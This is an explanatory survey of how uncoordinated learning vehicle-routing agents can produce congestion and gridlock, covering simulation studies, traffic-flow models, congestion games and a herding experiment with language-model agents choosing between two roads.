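# Congestion and gridlock when vehicle-routing agents learn without coordination

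## What routing agents are and what gridlock is

A routing agent is a program that chooses a vehicle's next road or its whole route. Some routing agents learn by trying routes, recording the trip times, and shifting toward the faster choices. Researchers study them mostly in simulation, with the aim of understanding cities where software routes a large share of the traffic. Roads have limited room, so how long a trip takes depends on what all the other agents choose. When many agents learn and act separately, traffic can become slower than it was before, and in some simulations vehicles never arrive. *Network-Constrained Policy Optimization for Adaptive Multi-agent Vehicle Routing* (Arasteh, Haghparast and Papagelis, 2025) describes a simulation of downtown Toronto in which a learned router did not get every vehicle to its destination, although plain shortest-path routing did.

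### Roads, demand and the simulator

Simulations of this kind represent a road network as a directed graph. Junctions are points, and each road is an arrow from one junction to the next, so a two-way street counts as two roads. The Toronto network has 52 junctions and 333 roads. It includes the main streets of the city center but omits the smaller ones.

A road can pass only so many vehicles per hour and hold only so many at once. In *Experiences with a simplified microsimulation for the Dallas/Fort Worth area*, Rickert and Nagel simulated part of Dallas, dividing each lane into 7.5-meter cells that hold one vehicle each. A 150-meter lane therefore holds 20 vehicles. A lane in their model let through roughly 1,600 to 1,800 vehicles an hour. When more vehicles arrive than the road can pass, a queue forms, and how soon it reaches back to the previous junction depends on how many vehicles the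 road can hold.

Demand is the list of trips that the network has to serve, each with an origin, a destination and a departure time. Arasteh and colleagues drew origins and destinations at random from the whole network and added vehicles at a steady rate, with at most 1,000 on the Toronto roads at any moment. They list this evenness as a limitation of their study, because real traffic bunches. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 29 real road networks, instead uses morning-peak trips, most of them generated from empirical data. The same trips recur on every simulated day, so day-to-day changes in travel times come from changed route choices or chance events in the simulated traffic.

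Most of the experiments use SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle along its own route, subject to lanes, traffic lights and right-of-way rules. The agents choose the routes, SUMO simulates the trips, and the agents learn from the resulting travel times.

### One routing decision

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, an agent might choose the next road for a vehicle that is approaching a junction on its way to a hospital. The agent's observation is the information it has at that moment, which includes at least the vehicle's destination and, in better-informed designs, which outgoing roads are congested. Its action is the choice of one outgoing road. Its reward, which arrives when the vehicle reaches the next junction, is the negative of the elapsed time, so 60 seconds on the road give a reward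 of −60. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general goal as finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. When every reward is a negative travel time, the quickest trip has the largest sum.

Judging a road by the next leg alone would not work, since a fast road may lead away from the hospital. The agent therefore keeps a Q-value for each action, which estimates the sum of all rewards from this junction to the destination. Here that means the remaining travel time, again with a minus sign. After each leg the agent corrects its estimate:

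Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this rule, s is the observation, a is the action, r is the reward just received, and max Q′(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value at the next junction. The learning rate α sets how much a single experience changes the estimate. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose the agent's Q-values are −240 for the eastern road and −300 for the northern one, so it sends the vehicle east. The leg takes 60 seconds, and the agent at the next junction estimates that the rest of the trip will take 200 seconds. With γ = 1, the new estimate for the whole trip is 260 seconds, up from 240. If α is 0.1, the Q-value moves a tenth of the way from −240 to −260, so it becomes −242.

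Arasteh and colleagues show that when α and γ are both 1, the rule gives the sum of the travel times of all the legs up to the destination, so a Q-value can be read as remaining travel time. In their experiments they set γ to 0.99, so a leg ten junctions ahead counts at about 90 percent of its duration, and they used neural networks instead of a table of Q-values. To make the agents try roads that looked bad, they had them choose at random every time at the start of training, then reduced the random share to 5 percent over 600 simulated episodes.

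This reward covers only the vehicle's own time. If the vehicle joins a queue on the eastern road and holds up thirty others, the delay later lowers the rewards for the decisions about those thirty, but nothing in the update links the delay to the decision that caused it.

### Agents at junctions and agents in vehicles

The agent in the example is an intersection agent, placed at a junction to tell each arriving vehicle which road to take next. The idea came from communications networks. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), a survey, traces it to 1994, when Justin Boyan and Michael Littman put a learning agent at each node that forwards data packets and named the method Q-routing. The router that failed in Toronto is Q-routing applied to cars. (The survey also warns of a clash of terms: in much of the literature "vehicle routing" means planning the stops of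 a delivery tour, which is a different problem.)

A vehicle agent belongs to one vehicle and usually picks a whole route before departure. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup in *RouteRL*, a software framework for experiments with such agents. Each simulated day, every vehicle chooses one route from a short list and follows it to the end; it can switch routes only the next day. Before choosing, a learning vehicle sees which routes earlier departures took. Its reward is the negative of its travel time. Each episode consists of a single decision, so the Q-value of a route is the negative of the expected travel time on it. Because a vehicle makes only one decision a day, a thousand trials on real roads would take a commuter about four years of working days.

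An intersection agent can steer a vehicle around a jam that formed after the vehicle set out. But it makes a separate decision at each junction, so the vehicle may go in circles and never reach its destination. A vehicle agent that chooses among complete routes cannot send the vehicle in circles, but it also cannot change the route if the road ahead fills up.

### Shortest-path routing

Experimenters usually compare a learned router with shortest-path routing, which computes the route with the lowest travel time for each vehicle and does not learn from one day to the next. The version without rerouting computes each vehicle's route only once. Experiments differ in which travel times they use. The 2025 Toronto experiment used travel times on empty roads, whereas *Network-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the Vehicle Navigation Problem* (Arasteh, SheikhGarGar and Papagelis, 2022)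 used travel times in current traffic.

With rerouting, a vehicle repeats the route computation as it drives. In the 2022 study, vehicles did this at every junction. In SUMO's version, described on its *Automatic Routing* page, vehicles look for the fastest route at a set interval, using current and recent speeds, and by default switch routes for any expected gain.

Shortest-path routing based on empty roads is a fairly weak baseline because it sends every vehicle with the same origin and destination along the same route, whatever the traffic. Rerouting is usually harder to beat, but not always. In the Toronto simulation of Arasteh and colleagues, rerouting cut the average trip from 230.4 to 221.2 seconds, but on an artificial grid of 30 junctions it lengthened the average from 130.4 to 134.8 seconds. The strength of a claim that a learned router "beats shortest path" therefore depends on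 which version the experimenters ran and on what network.

### Independent learning and coordination

In independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of its surroundings. A vehicle agent treats another car's choice of route as a road condition, like rain. The approach remains popular because it needs comparatively little computation and extends easily to large numbers of agents. However, Akman and colleagues note in their benchmark paper that an agent's surroundings keep changing while the other agents learn, and that there is often no guarantee that the learning converges.

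Coordination here means any arrangement that makes an agent's choice depend on what other agents know, plan or experience. For example, junctions can report congestion to each other, or a vehicle agent's reward can include the delay that the vehicle causes others. Agents can also train on network-wide information and then act on local information alone, an approach called centralized training with decentralized execution.

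Q-routing agents also share some information, because the update rule above contains the next junction's estimate. Arasteh and colleagues nonetheless treat Q-routing as uncoordinated because its agents have no explicit communication and cannot see congestion at neighboring junctions. That label seems fair, but it makes the Toronto failure harder to interpret. The agents that failed were acting separately and were also short of information, so we can't tell from the failure alone which mattered more.

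### Slow, unsettled and stopped traffic

Words such as "congestion" and "instability" can refer to quite different outcomes. The mildest is slower traffic, in which everyone still arrives, but later. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt and turned 40 percent of the vehicles into learning cars trained to minimize only their own travel time. The other vehicles' travel times rose by 1.7 percent, or about 20 seconds on a 20-minute trip.

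Traffic has settled when route choices no longer change much from one day to the next. Models of human commuters generally come close to a user equilibrium, a pattern in which no driver can save time by switching route alone. Learning agents may take very long to settle. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which cars that minimized only their own travel time needed training equivalent to several years of commuting, and in some cases did not converge. All the vehicles may still complete their trips each day while their routes keep changing. Settled traffic can also be slow, since a user equilibrium is possible even when every driver is stuck in a queue.

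Gridlock occurs when queues block one another in a loop, so vehicles cannot move even though roads elsewhere are free. Rickert and Nagel saw it in their Dallas simulation, where the first vehicle on each road of a closed loop was waiting to turn into the next road, which was also full. Their vehicles followed fixed plans, so gridlock does not require learning agents. The question is whether separate learning makes it more likely.

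Traffic simulations use different working definitions to detect gridlock. Rickert and Nagel declared the network gridlocked once the number of vehicles in it had stayed constant for more than 600 time steps (ten minutes of simulated time). SUMO applies its test to each vehicle separately and, by default, treats a vehicle as gridlocked if it has stood at the head of a queue for more than 300 seconds. This test also counts a car that has waited that long on a side street for a gap in the main-road traffic, even if there is no loop of full roads anywhere.

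Rickert and Nagel add that gridlock in the strict sense does not occur on real roads, because drivers pull out over the oncoming lane or take a detour. This may be too optimistic for a dense city center, where the oncoming lane may also be full, but it is a reason to interpret simulated results with care. Some of the gridlock in a simulation may occur because vehicles follow their instructions longer than people would.

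The completion rate, meaning the share of vehicles that reach their destination within the simulated time, can fall because traffic has stopped or because vehicles keep moving without ever arriving. When Arasteh and colleagues tested Q-routing on the Toronto network in 2022, it likewise failed to deliver all the vehicles. They blamed endless loops in the routes, whereas the 2025 paper blames gridlock. The cause matters for the remedy, since a rule against visiting the same junction twice would stop the loops but would not free a ring of full roads.

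## How a queue on one road spreads until the network stops

The loop of full roads that Rickert and Nagel saw in their Dallas simulation begins as an ordinary queue on one road. The queue becomes a problem for the rest of the network when it reaches the junction behind it.

### From a full road to a blocked junction

A single-lane road 100 meters long holds about 14 standing cars, since each car and the gap in front of it occupy about 7 meters. If 900 cars an hour enter and a traffic light at the far end lets out 600, the road gains 300 cars an hour, or five a minute, and is full in under three minutes.

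Once the road is full, it can admit only as many cars as it lets out, and the rest of the queue stands on the road behind, which is called spillback. Suppose the road behind also has one lane and 1,200 cars enter it each hour, 900 bound for the full road and 300 for an empty side street. Cars in a single lane leave in the order they arrived. Since three in four are bound for the full road, which takes 600 an hour, only 800 cars an hour can leave in total, and only 200 of those turn into the side street. The other 100 bound for the side street are stuck behind cars waiting for the full road. The second road therefore gains 400 cars an hour, more than the first one did, and fills in about two minutes.

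A turning lane would let the side-street traffic past, but only until the queue grew longer than the lane. A longer green light would not help. *Revisiting mesoscopic traffic flow simulation in SUMO* (2026), a paper on the simulator's coarser, faster mode, describes the same chain, in which turning vehicles fill a middle stretch of road and the first vehicle on the stretch behind cannot leave even on a green light. According to the paper, unbalanced turning is the main cause of congestion on city streets.

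### Four full roads around a block

Suppose four such roads form a loop around a city block, with 14 cars on each. If the first car on every road is waiting to turn into the next road of the loop, none of the four can move until another does, and all 56 cars stand still. The 52 cars behind them are stuck even if they are headed for empty streets.

A full loop can keep moving for a while, because each front car that turns off opens a space for the cars behind it. If half of all drivers turn off at each corner, the chance that four newly arrived front cars all want to stay on the loop, and so lock it, is one in sixteen. The risk of locking rises with time, because a front car that wants to leave is soon replaced by another, while one that wants to stay keeps its place until there is room ahead. As long as queues outside refill the gaps, the loop will eventually lock.

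A roundabout is a very small loop of this kind. Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing (2026), in *Slower but Faster*, replaced the traffic lights at all 16 junctions of a grid simulated in SUMO with roundabouts and kept every vehicle on a fixed route. On the regular grid, roundabouts gave lower delays than any type of traffic light at every demand level tested. On an irregular version of the grid, they did so only up to about 3.1 times the base demand of 1,472 vehicles an hour, at which point traffic broke down sharply. Cars entering a roundabout yield to those already in it, and Dailisan and colleagues note that such a priority rule cannot break a deadlock by itself.

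### Flow and density

Traffic engineers describe a road by the relation between its flow (vehicles passing per hour) and its density (vehicles per kilometer). Daganzo, Gayah and Gonzales (2010), in *Macroscopic Relations of Urban Traffic Variables*, use a triangular curve:

q = v · k, if k is at most k_c

q = w · (k_j − k), if k is above k_c

Here q is the flow, k the density and v the speed on an open road. Flow peaks at the critical density k_c and falls to zero at the jam density k_j, where cars stand bumper to bumper. The constant w is the speed at which a slowdown travels backward through traffic.

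In the example, 14 cars per 100 meters make a jam density of 140 per kilometer. With an open-road speed of 50 km/h and a peak flow of 1,700 cars an hour, which is typical of a lane in Rickert and Nagel's model, the critical density is 34 and w is about 16 km/h. A flow of 640 cars an hour can then mean two very different things: 13 cars per kilometer driving at 50 km/h, or 100 per kilometer creeping at just over 6 km/h. (The curve also corrects the example a little. A queue that moves forward at 600 cars an hour has a density of about 103 per kilometer, so the first road would spill back after roughly two minutes.)

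The macroscopic fundamental diagram applies the same idea to a whole district. It relates the number of vehicles on the district's roads to their average flow or, more usefully here, to the number of trips completed per hour. When there are few vehicles, adding more increases the number of completed trips. The curve then levels off, and beyond its peak, adding vehicles reduces completed trips, eventually to zero. Researchers first measured such a curve in Yokohama, in work published in 2008. Yokohama's streets were congested at peak hours, but according to Daganzo and colleagues they never became dense enough for a collapse. The evidence for the far end of the curve therefore comes mostly from models and simulations.

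### Why the falling side feeds itself

The standard explanation of the collapse is due to the traffic engineer Carlos Daganzo. He set it out in *Improving City Mobility through Gridlock Control* (2005), a working paper, and took the same approach in the article *Urban gridlock* (2007). He treats a district as a reservoir:

dn/dt = f − G(n)

The number of vehicles in the district, n, changes at a rate of f − G(n), where f is the number of vehicles entering per hour and G(n) is the number of trips completed per hour. Suppose G peaks at 6,000 trips an hour when n is 2,000, then falls by one trip an hour for each extra vehicle, reaching zero at 8,000 vehicles. With 4,000 vehicles in the district and 4,000 more entering each hour, inflow and completed trips balance.

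If 100 vehicles are added, completed trips drop to 3,900 an hour while 4,000 vehicles still enter, so the surplus grows and lowers completions further. In this example the surplus doubles about every 42 minutes, and the district is full in less than four hours. If 100 vehicles are removed instead, the process runs in reverse, and the district clears until it holds about 1,300 vehicles, even though the inflow is the same. On the rising side of the curve, a small surplus does not keep growing, because more vehicles also complete more trips.

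Daganzo uses "gridlock" for the entire falling side, so a city can be in gridlock in his sense while all its cars are still moving. His model can also reach a standstill. In one example, cars enter a crowded ring road faster than others leave it, and both rates shrink in proportion to the remaining room. If five cars enter for every four that leave, only five times as many cars as the ring had room for at the start will ever get in. If an operator admits cars only as fast as others leave, everyone eventually gets in.

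### Why even traffic does not stay even

The reservoir model counts the vehicles in a network but doesn't track where they are. In 2005 Daganzo argued that this omission does little harm if the network is uniform and destinations are evenly distributed. Five years later Daganzo, Gayah and Gonzales showed that when drivers turn without regard to traffic, vehicles become unevenly distributed even in a perfectly uniform network.

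Their simplest model has two identical roads. A fixed share P of the cars leaving each road turns into the other, and no car enters or leaves the system. With L as the length of a road, the density of the first one changes by

dk₁/dt = P · [Q(k₂) − Q(k₁)] / L

where Q is the triangular curve. On uncrowded roads this is self-correcting, since the fuller road has the larger flow and sends more cars across than it receives. On crowded roads the fuller road has the smaller flow. If both start at 80 cars per kilometer and a single car per kilometer moves from one to the other, the fuller road passes about 32 cars an hour fewer than the emptier one, and so it goes on filling.

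With the numbers used above, the two roads stay equally full up to an average of 34 cars per kilometer. Between 34 and 70, one flows freely while the other is congested. Above 70, which is half the jam density, one road fills completely and both stop. This splitting of one stable pattern into several is called a bifurcation. As long as some cars turn, the share that do affects how fast the roads settle into a pattern but not which pattern they reach.

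A larger network fails earlier because it can lock around any of its blocks. Daganzo and colleagues simulated a grid of one-way streets, with cars spread evenly at the start and each turning at random. Below a quarter of the jam density, gridlock did not occur even in 50 simulated hours. Close to a quarter, it took a few hours, and above that, less than an hour. They point out that in principle a network with just enough cars to fill four roads would also lock if the simulation ran forever, so it is more useful to ask how long gridlock takes. However, their cars never reached a destination, so the simulation left out the main way real traffic thins out.

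In *Analysis of gridlock risks in mixed traffic flow*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similarly narrow threshold in a simulation in which trips end. They modeled part of Shenzhen in SUMO, with 524 one-way roads and fixed routes, and ran the simulation 30 times at each demand level.

| Demand relative to baseline | Runs with gridlock (of 30) | Median time of first gridlock |
|---|---|---|
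| 96% | 0 | none |
| 98% | 14 | 69 minutes |
| 100% | 28 | 59 minutes |
| 102% | 30 | 44 minutes |
| 104% | 30 | 38 minutes |

An increase of a few percent in demand thus took the network from no gridlock to certain gridlock. Removing the residential streets and scaling demand to match reduced gridlock at the baseline from 28 runs to 17. The side streets had given vehicles no way around a jam because every vehicle kept its route.

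The study's test for gridlock was fairly lenient. A run counted as soon as one junction had low speed, full approaches and little outflow for one whole signal cycle (90 seconds for most junctions). Liu and colleagues cite Mahmassani, Saberi and Zockaie (2013) for the view that gridlock is a sustained failure of the network, not a temporary disturbance. Some of the 28 runs might not meet that standard.

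### Recovery is slower than collapse

*Clockwise hysteresis loops in the Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram* (Gayah and Daganzo, 2011) showed that when drivers do not adapt their routes, a network is more unstable while it empties than while it fills. Very congested areas clear more slowly than mildly congested ones, so traffic becomes less even after demand falls, and uneven traffic has a lower total flow. The same number of vehicles then moves more slowly after the peak than before it. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it appears on the diagram as a clockwise loop.

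### Jams as a contagion

A different group of models leaves out vehicles altogether and tracks only which roads are congested, much as an epidemic model tracks who is ill. Saberi, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2020), in *A simple contagion process describes spreading of traffic jams in urban networks*, adapted the standard model in which people are first susceptible, then infected, then recovered. The share of congested roads, c, changes as

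dc/dt = −μc + βkc(1 − r − c)

where r is the share of roads that have recovered, β the rate at which congestion passes to a road upstream, μ the recovery rate, and k (here not a density) the average number of roads feeding into a congested one. The ratio kβ/μ is the number of further roads that one congested road affects in an otherwise free network. A jam spreads if the ratio is above 1.

The researchers fitted the model to one morning of Google speed data from each of six cities: Chicago, London, Paris, Sydney, Melbourne and Montreal. The ratio was almost the same in all six when they counted a road as congested if traffic moved at less than a fifth of the road's maximum speed. In a simulation of Melbourne with the same cutoff, they estimated β = 0.0577, μ = 0.0812 and k = 2.12, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio rose when they raised demand. In the simulation, chains of congested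 roads leading back from a congested road grew about twice as long as when the researchers scattered the same speeds at random, which is what spillback should produce.

The model describes how a jam grows and shrinks over a morning, but it can't describe gridlock, because every congested road recovers at the same rate whatever happens around it. Saberi and colleagues also assume that a recovered road does not become congested again during the same peak.

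Jung and Eom (2025), in *Modeling Multistability and Hysteresis in Urban Traffic Dynamics*, tested the assumption about recovery on speed data from Seoul, Chengdu, Seattle and New York. The Seoul data covered 4,711 roads at five-minute intervals over three months. As the number of congested roads directly downstream increased, the chance that a free road became congested rose linearly, as in simple contagion, and the chance that a congested road recovered fell steeply. Speed data can't fully establish the cause, since neighboring roads may also stay slow together because the whole area is still busy. But blocked exits would have this effect, and the pattern appeared in all four cities.

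In their model a congested road recovers at the rate μ₀ξ^θ, where θ is the number of congested roads downstream and ξ is a number below 1. They solved it approximately for a network in which every road leads to two others and jams hardly ever start by themselves. With R as the contagion rate divided by μ₀, and R below one half, a network-wide jam can sustain itself if

ξ < (1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2

For R = 0.4 the limit is about 0.28. Suppose ξ is 0.2, so that each congested road downstream cuts the recovery rate to a fifth. Under the equations, the jam then dissolves if fewer than about 35 percent of roads are congested. If more are, it grows until about 90 percent are congested.

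Jung and Eom confirmed the effect in a simulated grid of 900 roads. As they slowly raised the contagion rate, congestion jumped at a certain value, and the network cleared only after they had lowered the rate below that value. Gayah and Daganzo derived the same hysteresis from the movement of vehicles. Because of it, undoing whatever set off a jam may not be enough to end it.

### What rerouting can and cannot do

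Most of these results assume that drivers keep to their routes or turn at random. Daganzo and colleagues also tested their two-road model with some adaptive drivers, who refuse to turn from the emptier road into the fuller one. This counteracts the imbalance, so the density at which the roads become unevenly loaded rises in proportion to the share of adaptive drivers. With the numbers used above, it rises from 34 cars per kilometer with no adaptive drivers to 50 with 30 percent and 70 with about 68 percent.

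Above half the jam density, two evenly loaded roads can keep moving if enough drivers adapt, but a disturbance that fills one road still stops both, even if every driver adapts. Rerouting delays gridlock by using spare room, and a network this full has too little of it.

Below that limit the benefit seems fairly robust. Gayah and Daganzo found that enough adaptive drivers also spread traffic more evenly during recovery, which makes the clockwise loops less likely. *On the impacts of locally adaptive signal control on urban network stability* compares rerouting with traffic lights that respond to local queues. The lights helped when congestion was moderate, but rerouting was more robust and also helped when it was heavy.

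Rerouting also needs parallel roads. In a simulation of Nairobi with adaptive drivers, traffic became unstable at only about 25 vehicles per kilometer of lane. Daganzo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of alternative routes and to a few key intersections that restrict the flow. In a locked loop, rerouting helps if a car at the front has another exit with room, and moving one such car can be enough to free the others. If the roads leading out are full as well, there is nowhere to send it. A longer route also keeps a vehicle on the roads for longer, an effect the two-road model leaves out. On the falling side of the diagram, every additional vehicle lowers the number of completed trips.

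The adaptive drivers in the model are also better informed than most routing agents, because they know which road is fuller at the moment they turn. They use this information only to avoid adding to the queue on the fuller road. They never rush to the emptier road together, so they cannot overfill it. Agents that rely on yesterday's travel times, or that all react to the same report, can crowd onto the road that seemed emptier and overfill it.

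## Why separate route choices overload the same roads

Economists and computer scientists model separate route choices as a congestion game, in which players choose among shared resources and each resource gets slower as more players use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced this class of games in 1973. In traffic, the players are drivers or vehicle agents, the resources are roads, and each player minimizes its own travel time.

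### User equilibrium and system optimum

Separate route choices should lead to a user equilibrium, which John Wardrop described in 1952. In this state, all the routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is faster. The system optimum, the pattern of route choices with the lowest total travel time, is usually different.

The simplest example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads connect the same two places. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. Since the second road never takes more than an hour, every driver chooses it, and every trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took the first road instead, the average trip would take 3/4 of an hour and nobody would be worse off. But each driver on the first road could then save half an hour by switching, so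 the better pattern does not last.

Drivers who choose their own routes ignore the delay they cause others. Suppose a road takes ℓ(x) minutes when x vehicles use it. One more vehicle slows each of the others by about ℓ′(x) minutes, the slope of ℓ, so it adds about x · ℓ′(x) minutes to their combined travel time. If each extra vehicle adds one second to the trip and 600 vehicles are on the road, a newcomer adds ten minutes to the others' combined travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, point out that this neglected term is essentially the only difference between the equilibrium and the optimum.

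Martin Beckmann and two co-authors showed in 1956 that the user equilibrium does minimize something, namely the sum over all roads of

∫₀^x ℓ(z) dz

where x is the traffic on the road. In Pigou's example the sum is x²/2 + (1 − x), which is smallest when x = 1. Total travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest when x = 1/2. Rosenthal's games have a similar sum for individual vehicles, and whenever one vehicle moves to a faster route, the sum falls by exactly the time that vehicle saves. It can't keep falling forever, so vehicles that switch one at a time eventually reach an equilibrium. Vehicles that switch at the same moment have no such guarantee.

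### A new road that slows everyone down

Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that adding a road can make every trip longer. *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012) gives a well-known version. Each morning 4,000 cars drive from A to B, either through C or through D. The roads A–C and D–B take x/100 minutes when x cars use them, while C–B and A–D always take 45 minutes. The cars split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

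If a link that takes no time to cross opens from C to D, the first driver to use it gets from A to B in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, A–C takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on A–D, and D–B is likewise faster than C–B. Everyone therefore drives A–C–D–B, and each trip takes 80 minutes. *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page by the Heidelberg mathematics lab HEGL, calculates that a driver who returns alone to an old route needs 85 minutes. The average trip would be shortest, at 64.7 minutes, if 500 cars used the link, but that is only slightly shorter than before the link opened. When drivers choose for themselves, the link makes each trip 15 minutes longer.

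Learning agents can run into the same problem. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) trained self-interested agents on a Braess network. The agents sent all their traffic through the middle link until the researchers added a toll.

### How large the loss can get

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. It is 4/3 in Pigou's example and about 1.24 in the 4,000-car example. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 on any network if travel times rise linearly with traffic, each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, flows are steady, and all the traffic gets through.

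When each vehicle is large enough to affect delays noticeably, the limit for linear delays is 5/2. *The Price of Anarchy for Selfish Ring Routing is Two* (2012) reports that two groups proved this independently in 2005. In the worst cases, a vehicle stays on a poor route because its own arrival would slow down the better one. This matters less in a city, and *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) cites an argument that 4/3 is the right figure once there are many vehicles. Such limits also cover some agents that never settle, as long as in the long run their average trip is no slower than the best single route would have been.

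The assumption of linear delays matters more. If the second road in Pigou's example takes x⁴ hours instead of x, the best possible average travel time falls to 0.47 hours while the equilibrium average stays at 1 hour, a ratio of about 2.15. Steeper curves can raise the ratio without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that even then, drivers at equilibrium spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would if someone routed them optimally.

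In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) note that studies of real networks find the ratio is close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. They proved that this holds for a large class of delay curves, but they also found a three-road network where it fails. In heavy traffic, a ratio near 1 is not very reassuring, because it can mean that traffic would be slow however well someone routed it.

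### A few large route planners instead of many drivers

If a few companies route all the vehicles, each has a reason to keep its own vehicles from delaying one another. *Fighting for Routes* (2023) calls this a network control game, in which each planner controls a share of the traffic and minimizes the total travel time of that share.

Suppose two planners each control half the vehicles in Pigou's example. If they send shares x₁ and x₂ of all traffic down the second road, the first planner's total is

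x₁(x₁ + x₂) + (1/2 − x₁)

The first planner's travel time is smallest when 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. The same condition holds for the other planner with the roles reversed, so x₁ = x₂ = 1/3 and the average trip takes 0.78 hours. A single planner achieves the optimum of 0.75 hours. The average rises to 0.81 hours with three equal planners and 0.92 with ten, and it approaches the 1 hour that results when drivers choose separately as the number of planners grows.

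The study tested this with planners trained by reinforcement learning on a small Braess network. One, two or three planners received data on the traffic on every road and divided their vehicles among four routes over 100 rounds. Results were averaged over three runs. In the version with linear delays, total delay was 150 at the optimum and 200 at worst. Theory predicts about 156 for two planners and 163 for three, and the trained planners ended up close to the predictions.

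Losses of 4 and 8 percent are mild, which suggests that a few big fleets would do much less harm than thousands of separate vehicle agents. But the arrangement may be hard to improve. Vehicles that can choose their planner prefer a smaller one because it routes them more selfishly. In the model, vehicles keep switching until all planners are the same size, which is the worst case for total travel time.

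### When the queue reaches the fork

The losses described so far cannot turn into gridlock because they come from a steady-state model. In such a model, every vehicle that enters a road also leaves it, and a slow road never blocks the one behind it. The model also cannot represent a full road with no flow.

Other models let traffic change over time and form queues, but in the standard version waiting cars take up no space, so queues cannot spill back onto the roads behind them. Sering (2018), in *Nash Flows over Time with Spillback*, calls this a big drawback and limits how many cars each road can hold.

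Suppose drivers choose separately at a fork between a short road and a detour to the same place, and the short road has a bottleneck. If the queue at the bottleneck has room, it should grow until both routes take equally long, after which some drivers take the detour. *Queue Spillovers in Transportation Networks with a Route Choice* (Daganzo, 1998) examines what happens when a queue of that length does not fit between the bottleneck and the fork.

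Israel and Sering (2020), in *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy*, give an example that shows how bad the result can be. With numbers chosen for illustration, it works like this:

- Cars reach the fork at 30 a minute, 900 in all.
- The short road holds 10 cars and lets out one a minute, so crossing it takes 10 minutes when it is full.
- The detour takes 20 minutes and has plenty of room.

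The short road fills in about 20 seconds, and a queue grows behind the fork. Drivers in that queue have to wait whichever way they are going. Once they reach the fork, the short road still takes 10 minutes and the detour 20, so they choose the short road. Nobody takes the detour, and the last car arrives after 15 hours. Good routing would get everyone there within about 50 minutes, and so would closing the short road.

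The slower the bottleneck, the larger the ratio, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit even though every driver is at equilibrium. Israel and Sering, however, derive a limit for networks whose road capacities exactly match the optimal traffic pattern. The limit is ce/(ce − 1), where e is about 2.718 and c is the smallest fraction of normal outflow that spillback leaves at any junction. Without spillback, c is 1 and the limit is 1.58. If spillback halves the outflow somewhere, the limit rises to 3.8, and when c is about 0.37 or less, the formula gives no limit.

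Traffic in this example still moves, at one car a minute. Israel and Sering rule out gridlock with a "no-deadlock condition", which assumes that full roads never form a loop. Their results therefore show that separate route choices can keep roads full while a detour stays empty, but not how often such roads would lock. In a result closer to a collapse, Daganzo found that when queues take up space, the same network can be stable in both an uncongested and a congested state, and a temporary disturbance can move it permanently from one to the other.

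### Herding between two bridges

At an equilibrium, drivers have no reason to change routes. Traffic can be much worse when many vehicles respond to the same information at the same time, which is known as herding. The thesis *Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Navigation of Vehicles* (Arasteh, 2021) illustrates herding with a network whose two halves are joined by two bridges, AB and CD. In light traffic, shortest-path routing sends every vehicle over CD, which is quicker. In heavy traffic, CD becomes congested, so the router sends every vehicle over AB. AB then becomes congested while CD clears, and the router sends vehicles back over CD.

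A made-up example shows the role of delay. Suppose CD takes 5 minutes when empty and AB takes 7, each bridge can carry 15 cars a minute, and 20 cars arrive each minute. The router updates its travel times every five minutes.

| Minutes | All cars go to | CD at the end | AB at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | CD | 6.7 min | 7 min |
| 5–10 | CD | 8.3 min | 7 min |
| 10–15 | AB | 5 min | 8.7 min |
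| 15–20 | CD | 6.7 min | 7 min |

The pattern then repeats every 15 minutes. Together the bridges can carry 30 cars a minute, so an even split would leave no queue. Instead, 50 cars are waiting for CD at the ten-minute mark. In a single lane that queue is about 350 meters long, and if it extends past the turn toward AB, the queue blocks the way to the other bridge too. Herding can therefore cause spillback even in a network that has enough capacity for everyone.

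More frequent updates would make the swings smaller. Arasteh suggests another remedy: learning agents at the junctions could split traffic by destination, for example by sending everyone bound for one of three destinations over AB and the rest over CD. This would not depend on reacting quickly to queues. In the thesis, this split is an illustration of what agents could learn, not an experimental result.

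### AI agents and people given the same warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested herding with language models and human volunteers. Players chose between two identical roads, each of which took 20 + 80s minutes, where s was the share of players using it. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip and is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1 and any loss comes from failing to reach the equilibrium.

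In the main experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 60 rounds, and the researchers ran each condition ten times. Every agent saw its own roads and travel times from the previous five days.

| Shared message | Average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min |
| The tip, plus a warning that many others may follow it | 95 min |

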